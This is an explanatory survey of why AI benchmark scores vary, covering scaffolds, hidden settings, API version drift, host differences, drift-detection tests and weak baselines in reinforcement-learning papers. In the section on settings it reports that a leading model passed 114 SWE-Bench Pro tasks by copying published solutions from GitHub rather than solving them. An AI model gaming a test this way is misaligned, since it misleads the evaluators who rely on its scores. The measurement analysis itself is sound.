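The typo results are more relevant to ordinary use than to leaderboards, because evaluators rarely add typos. Harnesses differ mainly in layout and wording, and changing those lowered Opus's score by no more than about 2 points. Rewording lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, which is larger than many leads, but GPT-5 was running at its lowest reasoning setting. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once and reported the worst of several, so chance accounts for part of every figure. They found that a single alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases, including swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

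The choice of prompt usually matters little for a current reasoning model on a short test with reliable answer extraction. It deserves more attention when the lead is only a point or two. It also deserves more attention when a capable model scores near or below chance, because the software may have failed to read its answers.

### What a scaffold does

With agents, the software has many more chances to affect the result. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a software project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The scaffold typically runs this as a loop:

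1. It sends the model the task, the instructions and a list of tools.
2. It searches the model's reply for a command. If it can't find a valid one, it may ask again or end the attempt.
3. It runs the command and returns the output, sometimes in shortened form.
4. As the record grows, it may drop or summarise earlier steps to fit the model's limit on text.
5. It stops when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

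*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tools in the SWE-agent scaffold, which include a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks code for errors and a search tool. In Brand and Denain's own runs with these tools, some models often failed to call them correctly and so failed the task. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in this set-up, while its developer reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed procedure for locating the fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

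Epoch AI later found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It concluded that no other choice affected the score more. The news site The Decoder reports in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* that the two models scored between roughly 55% and 72% across three scaffolds.

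An outside evaluator's scores can change for the same reason. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that scores on the benchmark improved significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

Two controlled experiments from 2026 had conflicting results on whether the scaffold or the model matters more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each.

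| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across scaffolds, while scores within a single scaffold varied by 2.5 to 5 points between models. Each model came first in one of the three scaffolds.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro and three publicly available scaffolds.

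| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

In this experiment, changing the scaffold changed the scores of two of the models by less than 2 points. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and between runs.

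Differences in study design account for much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues picked models with similar published scores and deliberately built different scaffolds, starting with one that never retried a failed step. Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds that were finished products, and their weakest model, Inkling, widened the gaps between models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks or more, so a better scaffold could add little. Between those two, switching either the model or the scaffold changed the score by less than 2 points. Kimi scored higher than GLM with two of the scaffolds and lower with the third, Pi.

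The reversals in both experiments could be due to chance. With 100 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the biggest gap between Zhang and colleagues' models. Their finding that a fuller scaffold helps is better supported, because all three models improved at each step.

Weaker models may depend more on the scaffold, as Inkling did. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 on that benchmark in Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's Codex. Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex raised the full model's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1%. The smallest model in Codex therefore slightly outscored the largest in Terminus 2.

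However, a more capable model isn't always less sensitive to its scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive, then tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 14 points between scaffolds, or by 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by 6 points.

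The 28-point figure probably overstates the effect of the scaffold alone. The fault mostly removed runs from the two scaffolds that did better, and if those runs involved harder questions, excluding them raised those scaffolds' scores. The scaffold that did worst also had different web tools.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold changed a model's score on the customer-service test tau-bench by up to 27 points. The experiment used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of 4 tasks. The change was not statistically significant for any of the three models, though the same scaffold scored worst with all of them.

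A developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. *SWE-Serve* (2026) presents a benchmark on the software that runs AI models for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. In their makers' scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% with Codex and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% with Claude Code. The change turned a tie into a 3.8-point lead for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that is a difference of only two tasks out of 53.

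Rankings may hold up better when the models are further apart. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the models' ranking stayed stable but their absolute scores were hard to predict from one scaffold to another. Starace also cites Gringras's large study of safety tests, which found only small scaffold effects when the evaluation format stayed the same. Comparisons of model safety may therefore depend less on the scaffold than comparisons of coding ability.

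### Settings that tables leave out

A developer can name its scaffold and still omit settings that affect the score, such as reasoning effort. Effort labels such as "high" have no common meaning. On Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI get 4,096 thinking tokens at "high" and 1,024 at "low". Dan and colleagues list the effort setting beside every score. In their main results, Claude Opus 5 at "xhigh" leads Claude Fable 5.1 at "high" by 0.3 points, which compares two configurations more than two models.

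The number of attempts matters too, and a scaffold can hide it. Brand and Denain note that some scaffolds generate several solutions and select one. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, it scores 70% on average. If the scaffold makes three independent attempts and always recognises a correct one, the average score is

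60 + 20 × (1 − 0.5³) = 77.5%.

A developer could describe either result as one submission per task. Real scaffolds can't always identify the correct solution, so the gain would normally be smaller. The extra attempts also cost more.

An agent with internet access can look up the published solution to a coding task instead of solving it. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it had passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the original 731-task test, a larger difference than the scaffold made for any model in the two experiments above. Scores from runs with and without open internet access are therefore not comparable.

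Time and token limits penalise slow or wordy models. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 of its 642 runs. It still passed 65 of those with the code it had already written. With more time, it could have passed at most the other 13, which would have raised its score from 94.9% to 96.9%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI sets generous token limits for SWE-bench Verified and has seen models reach them only in abnormal cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

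Omitting tasks usually matters less, though it can look suspicious. OpenAI ran GPT-5, like o3 and o4-mini before it, on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%. On the full set it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably much smaller than these extremes. Epoch AI omits 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and it calculated that dropping them would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark for a different reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as increasingly contaminated, which means that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

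When several settings differ at once, readers can seldom tell which one matters. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared launch tables from September 2026 and found different AutomationBench scores for the same models. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie suggests that the version of the test, the scaffold, the tools, the limits or the scoring may have differed. Opus led in both tables, but a developer that tested its own model under Meta's conditions and copied Opus's score from Anthropic's table would have gained 23 points relative to Opus without improving its model.

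One way to check a model's lead is to compare it with how much a change of agent software moves scores on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Google's table, which mixed set-ups. When the Center for AI Safety moved the full-sized GPT-5.4 from Terminus 2 to Codex on that benchmark, the model's score rose by 4.2 points, so a difference in software could account for GPT-5.5's whole lead. Claude Opus 4.7's 9.2-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is harder to attribute to software, though the same move raised the smaller GPT-5.4 models' scores by 12 to 15 points.

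## Observations of models behind an API changing over time

A model's score can change from one month to the next even if an evaluator keeps the prompt, settings and scaffold the same. The company that serves the model controls everything behind the API, and outsiders see only the replies and any version name attached to them. Version drift is change over time in the model or serving system behind the same API name. It happens when the company points an alias at a new version, or when a fault degrades a version that hasn't changed. People also use "drift" when different hosts get different results from the same open model, or when a company retires a version so that nobody can test it again.

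| Situation | What changes | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Alias moved to a new version | The model | A new version name, if the host reports one, or a lasting change in the replies |
| Serving fault | The software or hardware that runs the model | Worse replies, often to only some requests, but seldom the cause |
| Different hosts of one open model | The software, hardware and limits at each host | Errors, cut-off replies and gaps between hosts' scores |
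| Retirement | Access to the version | Failed requests or a notice from the company |

### Two versions of GPT-4

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both snapshots at once, so the researchers tested fixed versions and did not observe an alias changing. Their results show how much behavior could change for a user whose alias moved from one version to the next.

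| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Count "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Write code that passes tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

On both mathematics tasks, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in March and lower in June. On the prime-number task, it was 34.4 points ahead in March and 25.1 points behind in June, so a table could have ranked either model first depending on the snapshots used. Randomness can't explain changes of this size. On a set of opinion questions, two runs of the March GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June snapshots disagreed with each other on 27%.

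Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper's first version measured behaviour, which fine-tuning can easily change, and not capability. It scored code only on whether it ran exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for a revised version, GPT-4's score rose by 18 points between March and June instead of falling. The test had only 50 problems, so the improvement is uncertain, but the formatting clearly caused the apparent collapse.

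The paper's first version also tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The revised paper includes composites and still reports that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but its composites were chosen very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called every number with such an ending composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version. The score is therefore weak evidence that the March version could test for primes.

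Format can also make a newer version look better. On a test where an agent looks up facts in Wikipedia, GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the agent software could not read. The changes in score were real for anyone who used the same software, but they are weak evidence of which version knew more.

Other researchers have tracked a service over time instead of comparing dated versions. *ChatLog* (2023) describes daily and monthly collections of ChatGPT's replies to questions from 21 benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found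 that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This reversal is harder to interpret because they did not state how small a change their method could reliably detect.

A change can be visible even when a model's name has no date, because the host may report the version, as it did for Ayyagari's judges. Yorke had no such record when she ran GPT-4.1 under an undated name as a judge in May 2026 and again in August. About 19.3% of the outcomes differed between May and August, slightly fewer than the 21.2% that differed between same-day runs of a pinned version. This gives no sign that the model had changed, though she could not rule it out.

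### Faults under an unchanged version

Pinning a snapshot protects against an alias being moved to a different model, but not against a fault in the system that runs the snapshot. In reply to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and added, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

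In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving system changed the output of several Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on one kind of server corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for between a few days and about a week. A compiler bug in the step that selects the most probable tokens affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults produced different symptoms on each. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

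Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on its status page, lists the API among the affected services and dates one Sonnet 4 bug from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. Claude baselines run through the API that summer may therefore have scored too low. If 16% of requests were degraded throughout a test and the fault halved accuracy on those requests, a model that would normally score 70% would lose 5.6 points. At a fault rate of 1%, it would lose about a third of a point on a test with one request per question. An agent is more exposed because it makes many requests per task. If each of 50 requests had an independent 1% chance of being degraded, about 39% of tasks would contain at least one degraded reply, although the agent might recover from it.

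Few outsiders could have identified these faults while they were happening. Users complained, but an evaluator who got a low score for Sonnet 4 had no way to tell whether the cause was a fault at Anthropic, an unlucky run or a bug in the harness. Anthropic has since published the dates of the faults, so evaluators who recorded when they ran their tests can at least find the suspect results.

The software around a model can change too, even if the API doesn't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, the day it launched Claude Opus 4.7, it added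 an instruction to keep replies short. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anyone who tested Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days may therefore have recorded a slightly low score, while evaluators who sent requests to the API through their own scaffold were unaffected. Anthropic had seen no decline in weeks of internal testing before it added the instruction, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the users' complaints. Outsiders with less access are unlikely to detect such a decline by re-running one benchmark.

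### One open model, several hosts

For open models, the host is another source of error. Epoch AI tested five models on different hosts (gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two Kimi K2 models), and every model's GPQA-Diamond score varied between hosts, often for mundane reasons.

Some hosts refused requests because they had received too many. This mainly affected GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Other hosts returned empty or unfinished replies before reaching the token limit, or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA-Diamond properly, so Epoch AI excluded hosts that could not provide that many. An evaluator can spot most of these problems by counting errors and checking how replies end.

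A lost setting is harder to notice because the replies look normal. Epoch AI had tested gpt-oss at all three reasoning effort levels, so it could see that OpenRouter was not passing the correct level to Amazon Bedrock. An evaluator who had tested only "high" would have published an ordinary-looking score labeled with the wrong effort level.

How an evaluator treats failed requests can matter as much as the failures themselves. If a host fails on 10% of questions at random, a model that would score 80% gets 72% when failures count as wrong answers, and about 80% when the evaluator leaves them out or keeps retrying. Epoch AI counted failures as wrong when it tested hosts, but it normally makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score on its public leaderboard.

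Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This puts recent open models at a disadvantage when developers run them as baselines, because a developer is most likely to test a rival soon after its release, when hosts still have bugs to fix. The rival's own API is usually the best reference, but evaluators with secret test questions may avoid it because, according to Epoch AI, such APIs often offer weaker data security than other hosts.

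### Testing whether an API has changed

To test whether an API still behaves as it did last month, an outsider needs only saved replies from that time for comparison. Testing whether the API serves the model its provider claims requires a trusted copy of that model, which outsiders can run themselves only if the weights are public. They also need to set up the copy correctly, or the test will pick up differences caused by their own mistakes.

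Model Equality Testing, a method by Gao and colleagues, can address both questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as comparing two collections of replies to the same 25 prompts. It measures how many tokens match, position by position, and tests whether replies from the two sources differ more than replies from one source differ among themselves. Individual replies can vary at random without triggering an alarm, but the method needs many replies.

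Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper test that uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. It works as follows:

1. Send the API a single letter, "x", several times and record the log probabilities for the first token of each reply.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average the values for each token on each date, and calculate

   *S* = average absolute difference between the two dates, across all tokens.

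4. Shuffle the replies into two random groups many times and recalculate *S*. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one.

For example, if three tokens' averages moved by 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06, *S* would be 0.10. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles produced a value that large, the *p*-value would be 0.008, and a change would be the likely explanation.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small models and could detect a single step of additional training. The new method's overall detection score was 0.915, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeating 100 algebra questions from MMLU scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the new method and the algebra questions overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of an API would cost $0.14 a year with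 the new method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

They then monitored 189 API endpoints (a model at a particular host) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. Of these, 34 involved open models, but two hosts of open models, Chutes and Nebius, accounted for more than half of the endpoints, so this doesn't show that closed models are more stable. The rate varied between hosts. Fireworks, for example, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year and Chutes had 0.8.

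*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for detecting changes to a model from the text of its replies alone. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return log probabilities. The method uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. To find them, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different replies. Such near-ties are one reason a judge can be inconsistent at temperature zero. They also help to detect changes, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie and alter the mix of replies. The researchers tested the method on 131 endpoints and easily found suitable prompts on most of them. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of replies.

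These tests can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and a change they detect may be too small to affect a benchmark. A test with a one-letter prompt could also miss a fault that affects only long conversations. Frequent testing needs a strict threshold, because an hourly test at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. A sensible use is to check whether the API changed between the baseline run and the new model's run, and to re-run the baseline if it did.

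### Scores from different dates

Suppose a developer's new model scores 72% today, and its launch table puts this beside a rival's 70% from last spring. The difference contains two parts:

reported lead = lead over the rival today + change in the rival's score since spring.

If the rival's alias now points to a version that scores 73%, the new model trails it by a point, and the reported 2-point lead exists only because the rival was tested earlier. The claim may still be true of last spring's version, as long as the table names that version. Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Opus with year-old GPT-4 scores had a similar problem.

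A single re-run of a rival model can reveal only large changes in it. In Miller's example of a 500-question test, scores from repeated runs of the same set-up have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Two runs of an unchanged model would then differ by up to 5 points 95% of the time, so a 3-point difference may not mean that the model has changed.

Changing the judge can also shift a whole leaderboard. Arena-Hard's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so two current scores may already come from different judges. In Yorke's experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered GPT-4.1 mini's total by almost 4 points, even though the answers were the same. If a leaderboard changed its judge between editions and used the new judge only for new entries, some models would appear to rise or fall for that reason alone. Having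 both judges mark a few of the same models would show the average shift, but not whether the new judge favours particular models, so it is safer to have the new judge mark every saved answer.

Retiring a model can make a comparison that used it impossible to repeat. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge with an older Gemini Pro snapshot, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. Some of the models to be judged also became unavailable, and Ayyagari replaced them with their nearest successors. A team that makes such substitutions when repeating someone else's comparison is testing a different claim, even if the rest of the set-up matches.

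| Problem | Pinned snapshot | Log of versions, hosts, dates and settings | Stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias moves | Prevents it | Reveals it if the host reports versions | Preserve the old version's answers |
| Serving fault | No protection | Identifies results from the affected dates | Let people look for damaged answers |
| Hosts differ | No protection | Shows which host produced the score | Reveal errors and cut-off replies |
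| Baseline retired | Works until retirement | Identifies what the evaluator tested | Preserve its answers to the old questions |
| Judge retired | Works until retirement | Identifies the judge | Let a new judge mark the same answers |

A useful log includes settings that the evaluator did not choose. Rao and Callison-Burch requested their judges by undated model names and left reasoning effort at the default in their main runs. The default was medium for the OpenAI and Google judges. DeepSeek's own API defaults to high, but they used the DeepSeek judge through OpenRouter, which does not document its default. They later ran the judges at stated effort levels, and the results supported the assumption that the OpenAI and Google judges had run at medium in the main runs. They could not have done this check if the models had already been retired.

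Stored outputs made several of the checks in this section possible. Yorke could replace the judge because Arena-Hard had published the models' answers. When she scored her May run by the benchmark's own method, GPT-4.1 mini got 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%. Chen and colleagues also released all their prompts and replies, so anyone can remove the formatting marks from GPT-4's code and score it again. But Narayanan and Kapoor's test with composite numbers used new questions, so they could run it only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. They noted at the time that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months.

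## Replications of baselines in research papers

Papers on open models avoid some of the problems with APIs. Anyone can download and keep a model's weights, so another team can test the same baseline months later. Teams that have done this have often found that the original paper reported too low a score for its baseline, and that this accounted for some or all of the claimed improvement.

### How a baseline comes out weak

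Many of the disputed papers concern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and is trained to produce more of the kinds that earn a reward. The baseline is the same model before this training. It is often a base model, which has learned only to continue text, rather than an "instruct" version, which its developer has also trained to follow requests.

Suppose a base model can solve 65 of 100 problems. The evaluation harness cuts off ten of its correct solutions before they reach an answer and fails to parse the answers to five more, so the model scores 50%. Reinforcement learning then trains it to finish sooner and to write its answers in a format the harness can parse. The model now scores 65% without solving any new problems, and the paper accurately reports a 15-point gain.

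Base models are especially easy to misjudge. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a question with a wrong answer and then explained why it was wrong. A harness that takes the first letter as the answer records a mistake, although the model was only producing plausible text.

Default settings can also lower a baseline's score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that instruct models score lower without their chat template, the markers that normally surround each message. Some base models may do better without a template, so using the same prompt format for both kinds of model can put either at a disadvantage. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reports that papers also sometimes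 allow the trained model more attempts per problem than the baseline.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much answer extraction alone can contribute. On one science question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer was B. After reinforcement learning, it put the letter B inside a "\boxed{}" command, which mathematicians use to draw a box around a result. A program that reads only the box marked the first reply wrong and the second right. Lyu scored both models' saved replies again with a program that accepts either form, and calculated

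format gain = gain with the original program − gain with the program that accepts both forms.

On 500 questions of this kind, the first program measured a gain of 30.6 points and the second measured 9.8, so the format gain was 20.8 points. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the first program and 4.0 with the second, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. When other language models read a sample of the replies instead, that share was 77%.

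The share depends heavily on the model and the program. For a larger pair of models it was only about 2%, partly because that base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. The 82% figure shows that answer extraction alone can produce most of a large gain, but it isn't an estimate of the error in any published paper, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which programs to apply to which tests.

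### Seven papers and their baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) brought the problem to wide attention with an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven reinforcement learning papers that had drawn from 50,000 to more than 500,000 views each on X. For each paper, they compared the model's reported score before training with either the official score from Alibaba, which makes the open Qwen models, or a score from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard set-up. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much lower.

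*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the essay as an attempt to replicate the seven papers, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running any models. Their explanations for the low baselines are therefore informed guesses.

*Spurious Rewards*, the best-known of the seven, reported large gains on MATH500 even though it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. For example, it rewarded answers at random or rewarded only wrong ones. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the model's reported score before training as 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured that score as 64.3%. The last two columns below follow from those two figures and the claimed gains.

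| Reward | Claimed gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer in a box | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Correct answer to a single training problem | 24.4 | 73.8% | 9.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 75.9% | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |

The last column assumes that a better set-up would raise only the untrained model's score. If it also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would stand. Results from Hochlehnert and colleagues support the adjustment, at least for models trained on correct rewards. In their tests, three models that other teams had trained from the same base model scored 12.2 to 15.1 points above it. That range includes the adjusted gain of 13.9 points and is about half the claimed 28.8. They did not test models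 trained on random or wrong rewards, so the adjusted gains for those are less certain.

Another of the seven papers reported that training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. In the standard set-up, the untrained model scored 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Alibaba's own training had already produced an instruct version that scored 74.7%, slightly higher than the model trained on one example.

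In several cases the trained model did worse than the original model when properly tested. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand summary of the essay, gives two examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for being confident in its answers. On a school mathematics test, the untrained model reportedly beat the trained one once it was asked to put its answers in a box. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* introduces a similar method called Intuitor. Its trained model did not beat the untrained model's official score.

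The official Qwen scores come from "few-shot" prompts, which include worked examples, while some of the papers used none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which takes almost no effort. This standard is reasonable for a claim about new abilities but too strict for a claim that training helps under one fixed prompt.

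According to the summary, Chandak and colleagues suspected unsuitable temperature settings in three of the seven papers and problems with the answer format in at least two. Some of the papers may have had more than one problem.

A low baseline means the claimed gain has not been established. It doesn't show that the authors meant to mislead anyone, since a default setting, a carelessly written parser, or tuning only the new method would produce the same number. The method may still be useful, since most of the adjusted gains in the table above would be valuable if they held up.

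### How the criticised authors responded

In a later blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that papers report different baselines because models are sensitive to prompts. The team says its results held across several prompts. It also found that adding meaningless filler text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. The filler worked better than any standard prompt the team tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

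The filler's effect is almost as large as the 21.4 points claimed for random rewards. This supports the team's view that the model already has the ability and training only brings it out. It equally supports Chandak and colleagues' main objection, that changing the prompt could achieve much the same thing. The post links to the team's models and code, so other researchers can test the trained and untrained models in the same set-up.

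The team kept its main claim when it published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. The gain from random rewards is still 21.4 points, and the gain from correct rewards rose from 28.8 to 29.1. The published version adds the explanation that the training algorithm, GRPO, tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. Lyu gives the paper's gain from rewarding boxed answers as 13.8 points, down from the original 16.4. If the baseline is still 49.4%, the model trained on that reward would score 63.2%, about a point below the untrained model in the standard set-up.

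The one-example paper also examined the role of format, and Lyu notes that rewarding format alone recovered most of the gain in its experiments.

The published abstract of *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* still states that Intuitor matches GRPO on mathematics. A low score for the untrained model does not undermine that claim, because it compares two ways of training the same model, but the score does matter for the claim that either method made the model much better at reasoning.

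### Which gains survived a common set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues did re-run the models. They first changed one part of the set-up at a time and measured how much scores moved, using nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion weights. Their main tests were AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 problems, taken from American mathematics competitions, so one problem on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points.

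| What changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, AIME'24 | About 15 points |
| Random seed, AMC'23 | About 13 points |
| Temperature | About 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits the model to its more probable tokens | About 8 points |
| Computer cluster, AIME'24 | About 8 points |
| Evaluation software, AIME'24 | 4.5 points |

These are the largest changes among many comparisons, so the typical effect was smaller. Some of them could also be due to chance. For example, the 4.5-point difference between two software packages amounts to four answers out of 90, from three runs of 30 problems. A second model scored 26.6% with both packages.

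Short output limits also lowered scores, especially on harder problems, because the models ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Some of the original papers allowed 3,000 tokens and others more than 32,000.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested every model on the same software and hardware, each with its best temperature and the right template, and ran the small tests ten times. Tu and colleagues later ran some of the same models 32 times each. The models in this table all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on AIME'24 in the first set of re-tests.

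| Model | Reported score, AIME'24 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

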